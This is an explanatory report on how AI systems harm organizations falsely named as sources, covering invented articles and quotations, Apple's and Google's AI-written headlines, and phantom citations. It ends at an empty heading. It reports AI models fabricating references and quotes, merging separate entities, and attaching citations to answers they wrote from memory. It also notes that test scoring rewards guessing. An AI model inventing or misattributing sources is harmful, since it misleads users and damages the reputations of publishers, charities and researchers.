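# Harm to organizations falsely named as the source of AI-generated claims

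## How an AI answer harms an organization it names as its source

AI systems often name a source when they answer questions, such as a newspaper, charity, regulator or university. Sometimes this is misattribution, meaning that the named source did not produce the claim, quotation or document credited to it. A false answer of this kind misleads readers, often harms the person or business it describes, and also harms the organization it names as its source.

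Suppose a user asks an AI assistant about a private clinic and reads, "According to the BBC, a court fined clinic X for fraud," but no court fined the clinic and the BBC has never mentioned it. The user now holds a false belief and may cancel an appointment because of it. The clinic, here the described party, is falsely accused of a crime and may lose patients. The answer also attributes to the BBC, the named source, an accusation that its journalists never made, and the BBC's name is a large part of why the user believes it.

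Small changes to the example show that these wrongs can occur separately. If a court did fine the clinic, and a local newspaper broke the story, the user learns something true and the clinic has little to complain about. But the BBC is still credited with reporting it did not do, and the local newspaper loses the credit. If the assistant makes the false accusation without naming a source, the clinic is almost as badly off as before, but the BBC is not harmed. A remedy designed for one party can therefore fail to help another.

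An organization's line of business also doesn't determine whether it is the named source or the described party. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. Those publishers were described parties. A trade union that finds an invented statement attributed to it is both, because the answer presents the words as the union's and also tells readers something about the union.

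### Forms of misattribution

Many of the documented examples come from journalism because broadcasters searched for them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media, worked with the BBC and other members to examine more than 3,000 AI answers to news questions. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the failures they found into types, five of which affect a named source. One answer can contain several.

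An invented document is an article, report or web page that never existed. When asked whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, Google's assistant Gemini linked to articles that NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, had never published. ChatGPT also invented articles and attributed them to RTP in Portugal. The scholarly equivalent is the phantom reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes correctly formatted references that attach real authors' names to fictitious titles and are almost impossible to tell from genuine ones without looking them up.

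An AI answer can attribute invented words to a real speaker. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered a question about a refuse strike in Birmingham with quotations attributed to the Unite union and Birmingham City Council. Neither quotation appears in the pages it cited, and Perplexity put one under the heading "Key quotes". When an answer names both a speaker and a publication as sources of a false quotation, both may have to disown it.

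Sometimes the document exists but does not contain the claim. Perplexity cited Tagesschau, the news service of the German broadcaster ARD, as describing Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited page has no such description. This is harder for a reader to catch than a dead link because the publisher is real and the page opens and covers the right topic.

An AI answer can also credit a real claim to the wrong organization. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT's search tool 200 quotations from 20 publishers and asked where each came from. The center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that the tool credited one quotation, from a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel*, to an article in *Time*. Microsoft's Copilot similarly credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, with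 a finding about wildfire risk that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

In the last form, the AI repeats an opinion without saying whose it is. Copilot stated as fact that membership of NATO provides "the best security guarantees in modern history" and cited Czech Radio, but the cited page was an interview in which the politician Alexandr Vondra gave that view. Because Copilot left out Vondra, the broadcaster's name was the only one beside the opinion, though the answer never attributed it to the wrong speaker. Gemini went further and listed Sweden's SVT among the "critics" of Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics thought.

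### How a false attribution arises

A language model that has no documents in front of it writes from patterns it absorbed in training. False or unsupported content that it presents as fact is a hallucination, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain part of it statistically. They compare two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that does badly at the second must also do badly at the first. For a model fresh from its initial training they prove that

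error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but false ones, and δ a measure of poor calibration that they argue is small after this stage. The bound bites when a fact follows no pattern and has many plausible wrong versions. Their example is birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

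Facts about who published what are similar. Hundreds of outlets could have run a given story, but few did, and the training data may record which ones did only once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues give an example, though they don't use it to make this point. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three gave the wrong title and year. One placed the work at Harvard and another at MIT, crediting each university with a dissertation that does not exist.

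Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives this explanation along with two others. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them.

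Recent models still invent sources when they work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Across all 26 models, references that led to a real paper gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time but the correct author list only 51.7% of the time, typically because the model kept the true first author and made up the rest. The prompts demanded a full reference, which probably made errors more common than in ordinary use.

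Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy. The system turns the user's question into a search, retrieves documents, gives the model passages from them, and has it write an answer that cites those passages. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) sums up the result as greater accuracy, "but not 100%". The problem for a named source is that the model can cite it for a sentence that came from somewhere else.

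One reason is that the model may not run a search. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025, and found no logged visit to any website for 15.6% of them. Seven percent of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-4o models pointed to pages missing from the search log, so either the log was incomplete or the model was citing from memory.

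Alternatively, the system may fetch a page and cite it even though the model ignored it. To detect this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took questions that a model had answered from retrieved passages, changed a value such as a date everywhere in those passages, and asked again. If the model still gave the original value, it was answering from memory rather than from the page. Six fairly small open models answered from memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims. The rate rose with the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

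The four models that cited reliably attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as when they had used the page. Each of those citations pointed to a passage that had been edited to give a different date from the one in the answer. Automatic checkers that score whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the page. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites the passage that best agrees with what it has already written. Outside the experiment, memory and page will often agree, and then the citation misstates where the answer came from but not what the publisher said. The publisher is harmed when the two differ, as they will whenever the page is newer than the model or corrects a common mistake.

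Entity conflation, the merging of facts about two different people or organizations into one account, can produce a false claim without any invented facts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) studied it with 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed that a model can build a false biography out of true statements. *AmbigDocs* (2024) examined the same problem in retrieval, where a search for one name returns pages about several entities that share it, and called the result a "merged answer". In the clinic example, the BBC might have reported accurately that a clinic in Leeds paid a fine. When a user asks about a clinic of the same name in Bristol, the answer says that the Bristol clinic paid the fine and links to the BBC's article, so the BBC appears to accuse the wrong clinic.

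Caulfield argues in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* that conflation is much more common than hallucination in the strict sense, and that most errors in search-based answers come from bad synthesis or bad weighting of sources. This is his judgement after fifteen years of teaching students to check facts, and he offers no count. He adds that people also conflate facts, and his main example is a fact-checking organization that confused the order in which the Nobel Prizes are announced with the order in which they are presented. The title of a trade column, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026), summarizes the general point well.

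Summarizing causes less noticeable harm, because a summary has to leave things out and can easily drop a phrase like "the senator said at a hearing that". Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three AI tools questions about up to 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. In the answers, a senator's opinion became an uncontested statement about the app's dangers, and worries quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. The researchers call this "attribution drift". They had only 40 answers, coded by one person, so the study shows that the pattern exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

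### Routes of harm to the named source

The most direct harm is loss of trust. When an AI answer attributes a false story to the BBC, readers who discover that it is false may blame the BBC, and those who don't may think the BBC takes sides. SVT's evaluator was troubled by the second possibility because a public broadcaster depends on its reputation for impartiality. NRK observed that when an invented link on a polarizing topic leads nowhere, readers might conclude that NRK had removed an article without explanation. A denial would not fully remove that suspicion, because a publisher that had quietly deleted an article might deny it too.

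If readers think a source is unreliable, they have less reason to open its pages or pay for them, so it may lose visits and sales. When an answer credits the wrong outlet, the real author also loses the visit. Tow Center found ChatGPT citing a website that had copied an entire *New York Times* feature. AI answers can also use a source without crediting it. Strauss and colleagues estimate that a typical answer from Gemini or Perplexity left about three relevant pages uncited. The evidence on financial harm is thin, though. Tow Center describes a risk of reputational damage, but neither its test nor the toolkit includes an estimate of lost readers or revenue.

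False attributions also create work for the organizations named. Establishing that a document never existed takes longer than finding one that does. RTP's online team had to confirm that the articles ChatGPT cited were not theirs. Evaluators at CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, searched the broadcaster's output for statements that Gemini had credited to "CBC News" and found nothing similar except in interviews with experts. The EBU and BBC project itself took staff time at 22 organizations to check other companies' products.

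The party described in the answer may also blame the named source. The clinic's managers, shown the answer by a worried patient, could reasonably write to the BBC first, because the answer attributes the accusation to the BBC, which has a complaints department and a legal team. The BBC can correctly reply that it published no such accusation, but it must still search its archive, take advice and persuade an angry correspondent.

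### Why the cost falls on the source

Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. A reputational externality is damage to the reputation of someone other than the AI's provider or user, and neither of them bears the loss. The provider decides whether a model must search before it answers, whether any system checks the finished sentence against the cited page, and how readily the model declines to answer. The user decides whether to open the link. Both weigh the effort against their own benefit, without counting the damage to a named source such as the BBC.

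In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, partly because it refused 52.1% of the requests. Each refusal benefits authors and journals, but it leaves the user without an answer and the provider at risk of looking unhelpful. The test scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize encourages guessing instead, because it penalizes a wrong source no more than no answer. Users also have reasons not to check sources. *New sources of inaccuracy* warns that people may rely on AI-generated content without knowing it and treat it like a traditional information source.

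The named source often cannot see the answer that misrepresents it. If a newspaper misquotes the BBC, the error is public, and the BBC can ask for a correction that will reach roughly the same readers. An assistant's answer appears on one person's screen and may differ the next time, so a publisher that tries to reproduce a reported error may get a correct answer. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT twice about one *Washington Post* article, it credited the *New York Times* the first time and the *Post* the second.

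False citations also do some harm to providers, because customers who notice them may leave. OpenAI told the Tow Center that it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy, that the test was not typical of how people use the product, and that misattribution was hard to address without the researchers' data. The last point is fair, but a falsely named source has the same problem, because the provider holds the records of what its system told people. Licensing deals gave publishers little protection in 2024. ChatGPT frequently cited the *New York Post* and *The Atlantic* wrongly, even though both had agreements with OpenAI. In the main report of their study, the EBU and BBC ask for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their content, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. More control would not prevent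 every false attribution, because an assistant can invent a BBC story without using any BBC content.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that liability is one of the main ways the public can demand accuracy from companies. Its example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later withdrew. As a user, that customer had a direct claim on the company. An organization named as a source usually has no contract with the user, and often none with the provider, so it needs another legal basis for a claim.

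### Four legal claims

Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone other than its subject, that damages the subject's reputation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this long-standing law can already deal with language models, even though no human spoke the words. Defamation law fits the clinic's case well. The BBC's argument would be less familiar, because it would have to show that crediting it with a false report damages its own reputation.

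The other three claims protect names and the trade that depends on them. Trademark confusion occurs when a business uses another's mark in a way likely to mislead people about who made, sponsored or approved something. Passing off is presenting one's own goods or content as someone else's. An AI company that presents its own text as the BBC's comes close to passing off in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Dilution is the weakening or tarnishing of a famous trademark. US law doesn't require the owner to prove that any buyer was confused, but it does require proof that the mark is famous, which excludes a local newspaper or a small charity.

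## AI-written headlines under publishers' names at Apple and Google

Apple and Google have put AI-written headlines directly beside publishers' names, where readers had little reason to suspect that anyone but the publisher had written them. People who ask an AI assistant a question, by contrast, know that software wrote the reply, even when it credits the BBC.

### False news alerts on iPhones

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features that Apple began releasing for its newer phones, tablets and computers in October 2024. One of them shortens the notifications that apps send to a device's screen. If an app has sent several, a language model condenses them into one message, with a semicolon between items. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that Apple used a small model of its own that ran on the phone.

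The earliest known error in a news summary came on 21 November 2024, when the feature merged three *New York Times* alerts into one that began "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but he had not been arrested. Ken Schwencke, an editor at the investigative news site ProPublica, posted a screenshot of the summary. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reports that the BBC could not verify the image and that the *Times* declined to comment.

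Apple launched the feature in the UK in December. Within days, some iPhones showed an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly, and The Verge's *Apple’s AI summary mangled a BBC headline about Luigi Mangione* (2024) covered the incident on 13 December. Later that month, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called on Apple to drop its news summaries. Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology desk, called such false reports "a blow to the outlet's credibility" and a danger to the public's right to reliable information.

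Two more errors appeared within hours of each other on Friday 3 January 2025. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traces both to genuine BBC stories. Littler had won his semi-final at the darts world championship the night before, but the summary said he had won the title when he had not yet played the final. The other summary, seen by some users of the BBC Sport app, read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the BBC's story was apparently about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player, so the summary seems to have confused the two men (entity conflation). Nadal, whom the false claim described, had his own reason to object.

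Apple first replied publicly in early January, about a month after the BBC's complaint, as Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) reported on 7 January. Apple said the feature was still in beta testing. According to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*, it also promised an update to "further clarify" when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Critics replied that a clearer label would not make the summaries more accurate.

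The next errors appeared under the name of *The Washington Post*. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) recounts that one summary falsely stated that Pete Hegseth had been fired and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio. A day later, another summary stated that the Senate had confirmed Rubio's successor as senator, a choice that belonged to the governor of Florida. The *Post*'s technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, publicized the mistakes.

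By 17 January 2025 Apple had suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its next software update. It called the suspension temporary. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes the decision as a rare U-turn. Much of the detailed record comes from the BBC, which was a party to the dispute, but the BBC published screenshots of the false alerts, and Apple responded by withdrawing the feature.

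### Why the errors looked like the publisher's

The BBC's app had sent real alerts to these phones. Apple's software replaced them with a line of its own, shown where BBC alerts normally appear and next to the BBC's logo. The only sign of the change was a small icon that marked the notifications as grouped. A reader had to notice the icon and know that it meant an AI model had rewritten the text.

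The iPhone alerts went further than a chatbot's false citation. When a chatbot writes "according to the BBC", a cautious reader can doubt the chatbot without doubting the BBC. The alerts had no such phrase, so the BBC appeared to be speaking for itself. The other stories in the Mangione and Littler alerts were accurate, so a reader who already knew about one of them, such as the police raid in South Korea, had extra reason to believe the rest. The alerts also reached people who had installed the BBC's app and agreed to receive its news, an audience whose trust the BBC most needs to keep.

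Like chatbot answers, the summaries were hard for the BBC to see or correct, because each one depended on which alerts had reached a particular phone. A correction sent to every user of the app would have told many of them about an error they had not seen. Willison concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarize headlines without human review. No editor can review text that differs from phone to phone, so following this advice would mean not summarizing news alerts this way.

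### The return of Apple's summaries

Apple later restored the news summaries with a prominent red warning. Pearl links to a July 2025 Ars Technica article on their return, which suggests that the suspension lasted about six months.

It is unclear whether the errors continued. In August 2026, Pearl wrote that the *Washington Post* alerts "may have been the last such incident" and gave no later example. This is only modest evidence of improvement, because the errors of 2024 and 2025 came to light when journalists happened to see them on their own phones and posted screenshots. Readers who have seen a red warning may no longer think a mistake worth posting. iPhone users can report a bad summary to Apple, but at the height of the dispute Apple did not disclose how many had done so.

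### Google's AI headlines in Discover

Google Discover is a feed of news and other articles that opens on many Android phones when the user swipes right from the home screen. Google had already added AI-generated summaries to the feed when it began to replace the headlines as well (Android Authority, 2025). Hollister (2025), an editor at The Verge, described the change on 2 December 2025 in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*. The Verge was one of the publications affected.

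Most of the new headlines had about four words. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect the Steam Machine, an upcoming games computer, to be priced like a console. Google's version was "Steam Machine price revealed", although the computer's maker had revealed no price. A story about one German retailer that sold more AMD than Nvidia graphics cards in one week became "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". Hollister conceded that some of the headlines were fine.

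He had two main objections. The first was that readers would assume the publication's journalists had written the clickbait, because its name stood right beside the headline. Google disclosed its use of AI only to readers who tapped "See more", and didn't specify what the AI had generated. Hollister's other objection was that publishers lost control over how they presented their own work, as if a bookshop had replaced a book's cover. This objection applies even when the new headline is true. For example, Google later put the accurate but dull headline "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut" on a Verge story about sharper text and more accurate colours.

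Google's answers changed over the next two months. In December it called the headlines "a small UI [user interface] experiment" that changed the placement of existing headlines. The Decoder pointed out that the results broke Google's own Discover rules against clickbait. Hollister reports in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI* that by late January 2026 Google was describing the headlines as a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". Google now said that each one summed up a topic covered by several sites and was "not a rewrite of an individual article headline".

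Google concedes in that defence that no publisher wrote the words. If the headline is Google's, showing it with a publication's story and photograph credits that publication with Google's text. In January, Google placed "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a *PCMag* article that explained, in answer to a reader's question, why that claim was false. Anyone who saw only the feed would think that *PCMag* had reported the reversal, and anyone who opened the article would find the magazine apparently contradicting its own headline. Jim Fisher, who wrote the article, told Hollister that this made him feel "icky".

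Other headlines belonged to different stories. One announced a 3D display technology from Leia but linked to a TechRadar article about another firm, Visual Semiconductor. Hollister had seen some improvement since December. More original headlines appeared alongside the AI ones, though they were often cut short, and the AI headlines were no longer limited to about four words. His examples are easy to check against the linked articles, but they come from one person's phone and can't be used to estimate an error rate. He disclosed that The Verge's parent company was suing Google over advertising technology at the time.

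Google has continued this approach since January. In March 2026 it tested AI-written headlines in its main search results. In one test, a headline that teased Microsoft about how it was renaming Copilot became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In October, Southern (2026), in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, found job listings for teams that would generate and recommend AI content for the Discover feed. Under an internal plan that Southern (2026) reported on 30 November in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About*, the feed could cover events that no one has written about. Such an item would have no article to misrepresent, and any harm to a publisher would depend on whether Google put the publisher's name on it.

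### Which remedies protect the publisher

Apple first promised a clearer label. A label can prompt users to check an alert, but it does not identify the false item or supply the true version. It may help the publisher more, because it can show that Apple wrote the line. This works only if readers see the label next to the headline, which they did not on Discover, and then blame the company it names. The BBC's later research on AI assistants is relevant to whom readers blame. A warning that is always shown can also harm the publisher, because it casts doubt on accurate alerts too.

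Italics are a weaker form of label. In January 2025 Apple began to italicize the remaining summaries, those for apps outside news and entertainment. The italics give some warning to users who have learned what they mean, but most people associate italics with emphasis or titles, and someone who sees a screenshot on social media may never have used an iPhone.

Apple's summaries were optional from the start, and the same update let people turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. This protects users who turn the summaries off, but the BBC is still exposed to errors on every phone where they stay on, and users have little reason to consider the BBC's reputation when they choose.

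An opt-out would let publishers decide whether AI-written headlines appear under their names. Apple did not include one in its January 2025 changes, and Google did not offer one in its replies to The Verge. An opt-out seems technically feasible for Apple, which was able to exclude all news and entertainment apps at once. On Discover, publishers would lose very little if they could insist on their own headlines, but if they had to leave the feed to avoid AI headlines, they would lose the readers who find them there. Users would also benefit, but only when reading outlets that had opted out.

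Suspension protected both sides completely while it lasted, but users lost a feature that some presumably liked. RSF wanted Apple to keep the news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told BBC News that companies had no systematic way to guarantee this without human oversight. Apple brought the summaries back anyway, and admits through the red warning that some risk remains.

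As a simpler remedy, Fisher proposed that Discover show the headline the publication wrote and, if Google needs a summary, use the one publishers already supply to search engines. This would protect both readers and publishers, because no model would rewrite the headline. But it would also remove most of the reason for the feature, which Google values because it combines several sites' coverage into one item.

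On 30 November 2026 Apple announced commercial partnerships that bring publishers' reporting into the answers of Siri AI, its voice assistant. The partners include the BBC and *The Washington Post*, both of which had seemed to have written false alerts less than two years earlier. Siri AI will link to its sources, which makes an answer easier to check than a one-line notification. If its terms cover false attribution, a contract could also give a publisher a direct claim against the provider, which most named sources lack. *The Atlantic* is another partner, and its earlier agreement with OpenAI did not stop ChatGPT from citing it wrongly. iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) notes that Apple has promised more accurate answers but has not supplied figures to show how much better they are.

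## Invented records and spokespeople at The Guardian, the Red Cross and EFF

Between 2023 and 2026, The Guardian, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in the United States, were credited with material that never existed. They had no original to compare it with, whereas the BBC could point to its own story to show how Apple's software had garbled its alert.

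### Missing articles at The Guardian

In 2023 a researcher asked The Guardian about an article it had apparently published a few years earlier. Staff searched for it and asked the reporter named in the byline. According to MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*, staff concluded that ChatGPT had made the article up. Chris Moran, The Guardian's head of editorial innovation, wrote that the invented piece "even seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it". A student then asked the archive team for another article by a named journalist, and The Guardian found no trace of that one in its systems either.

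The byline made the fake article harder to expose. A language model learns from its training data which journalists write about which subjects, so it can attach a plausible name to an invented headline. A reporter who has written hundreds of articles can't rule one out from memory. An empty search result doesn't prove the article was invented, because an editor may have changed the headline, the researcher may have the wrong date, or the paper may have taken the article down for legal reasons. Staff have to exclude each of these explanations first.

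Some readers may not believe that a missing article never existed. Moran warned, in remarks that Futurism quoted, that invented sources "could well feed conspiracy theories about the mysterious removal of articles" on sensitive subjects. NRK later had the same worry. The Guardian formed a working group and a small engineering team to study generative AI. Their work could improve the paper's own use of such tools, but it gave the paper no way to stop ChatGPT from inventing more Guardian articles.

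### Requests for invented records at the Red Cross and in libraries

The ICRC, whose archives researchers use heavily, issued a public warning in December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The ICRC's *Important notice* explains that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

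The ICRC also assured readers that a missing record "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". It does much of its work in confidence, so a researcher who can't find a document might easily suspect it of secrecy. Some models do decline to answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in the test by Topaz and colleagues, so the notice goes too far when it says that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists.

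The ICRC did not disclose how many enquiries it had received about invented records. Sarah Falls, chief of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that ChatGPT now generates about 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Vergano does not report how the library arrived at this estimate. Only some of those emails contain invented citations, so the share of enquiries about non-existent material is below 15% by an unknown amount.

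Librarians have also met the suspicion that the ICRC anticipated. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* describes users who insist that titles a chatbot invented are real. In *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, Ojala (2026) reports that the requests keep coming, despite having expected them to tail off as people learned about hallucination.

Libraries often have to search for invented records attributed to other organizations. If a chatbot invents an article in a medical journal, the user may ask a university library to find it. The library then spends staff time on the error, even though the chatbot never mentioned the library. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification. A limit would protect the library's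 budget, but staff could miss obscure records that do exist.

### The difficulty of proving that a document does not exist

Emilia Marcyk, who runs reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, says that a librarian can't prove that a reference is false. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Marcyk describes checking where the article would appear if it were real and reporting that it isn't there. Before ChatGPT, Marcyk could be fairly sure that a citation someone sent in referred to something real, even if it was hard to obtain.

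The search is harder for archives. Many libraries may hold a published book, and shared catalogues will list it, but a letter or case file may exist in only one box in one building and may not be catalogued yet. Falls says it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

Researchers who audit reference lists have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, began with 464 suspect references and could confirm only 30 as invented after checking them by hand. One of these gave a real paper's title and venue but replaced all its authors with other prominent scholars in the field, so a search for the title alone would have found a match.

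Automatic checks can also flag genuine references as fabricated. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrected an earlier version of the same audit, which had reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models were untraceable. Most of those citations were to real works, but the software had misread them from PDF files. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that İlter could check, or 0.14%. Some references remain unresolved even after a careful search. *GhostCite* (2026) describes one that appears only in Google Scholar's citation records, and suggests that a group of researchers may be citing an internal paper that outsiders can't see.

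### EFF's invented staff

The Guardian and the ICRC heard from people who were trying to find a source, while EFF found false quotations already published as news. EFF described cases at four outlets in September 2025. In June 2026 it added a fifth, News-USA Today, a site separate from the newspaper *USA Today*.

| Outlet | Date of articles | Person quoted | Response to EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander | 19 April 2025 | Eva Galperin (real) | None |
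| WinBuzzer | 13 and 26 June, 27 July, 27 August 2025 | Galperin and Corynne McSherry (both real) | Editor apologized |
| Arabian Post | 18 June 2025 | "Linh Nguyen" (invented) | Removed the article |
| WebProNews | 24 July and 2 September 2025 | Galperin and McSherry | None, then a new false attribution |
| News-USA Today | About April to June 2026 | Six invented people | None, then a new false quotation |

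News-USA Today quoted five non-existent EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site quoted "Jared Cohen", another non-existent person, as EFF's executive director.

Only WinBuzzer confirmed that AI was responsible. Its founder and editor, Markus Kasanmascheff, told EFF that he used AI tools for research and citations and had not checked their output well enough. He had also noticed that the tools made up quotations from EFF in particular. This is probably because EFF comments on so many technology stories that a model trained on them will often add an EFF quotation where one usually appears. AI is a reasonable suspicion for the other outlets, but EFF acknowledged that some of the errors might be "human sloppiness".

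EFF's reputation depends on what people believe it stands for. It said the statement WebProNews attributed to McSherry was "not at all in line with EFF's stance", so readers could have concluded that EFF had changed its position. Galperin and McSherry could deny having spoken, but when a spokesperson is invented, EFF has to establish that the person never worked there. To check whether Linh Nguyen had, it relied on its staff's memories and looked for anyone of that name working in digital privacy.

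EFF could do little beyond writing to the outlets and publicizing the errors. Copyright law didn't help, because an invented quotation copies nothing and EFF lets anyone republish its real work with credit. Trademark law may offer more protection, and *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* tests how it applies to invented articles. EFF's posts don't mention legal action and end with advice on spotting fake news, which EFF concedes is an unfortunate burden to put on the public.

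### How invented references spread

A chatbot's invented book title usually misleads one person, but a newspaper can spread it to thousands. In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and not checked. The list credited invented books to real authors, and EFF notes that 10 of the 15 recommendations were false. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that requests for invented books began in late 2022 and rose after the list appeared, with patrons asking for the same fake titles.

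References in academic papers can last much longer. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. A search turned up another version, dated 2022, in a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reproduces part of Williamson's account. Each part of the reference was plausible because Williamson had written about these subjects, published in the first journal and worked with Piattoeva. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a later study of the same invented article, which found that such references combine real authors, journals, dates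 and keywords in predictable ways.

The librarian Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* how indexing makes an invented work look real. Google Scholar tries to match each reference in the papers it covers to a document. If it finds no match, it may create an entry labeled "citation", usually with no link to a text. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented work can also get an entry, which then collects citations. The invented Williamson and Piattoeva work had 43 citations. Some publishing platforms also turn references into links to the reader's library. An invented article can then appear there as a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy that sends the request to a librarian.

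Giving a chatbot web search does not reliably break this cycle. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the phantom paper. It said the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that cited it. The paid version sometimes recognized the fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors exposing it. Public denials, such as the ICRC's notice or EFF's posts, may therefore help later searches as well as human readers.

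People spread false references long before chatbots existed. The publisher Elsevier once made up an article to show authors how to format a reference, and *The mystery of the phantom reference* reports that nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science index cited it. *GhostCite* found 16 conference papers that cited a real machine learning paper with the same wrong details, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to the faulty version. Even Williamson's phantom may have begun with a human mistake, because Tay found papers citing it dated 2019 and 2021, though they came from poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong.

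AI has probably greatly increased the number of invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. They treated the rate of failed searches before chatbots as ordinary error and attributed the excess to AI, estimating 146,932 invented references in 2025. Subtracting the earlier rate avoids the mistake that İlter corrected, as long as ordinary errors did not also become more common. The exact number is still uncertain. For PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, they estimated 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Tay cites an audit in *The Lancet* that confirmed only 4,046 in the same archive between 2023 and early 2026, though it checked only references with a PubMed identifier. Both studies found a steep rise.

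Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published versions. They expect future models to learn such references from the published papers. Tay doubts that this matters much, because any one false reference is a tiny part of the training data, but knows of no study that has tested it directly.

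### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

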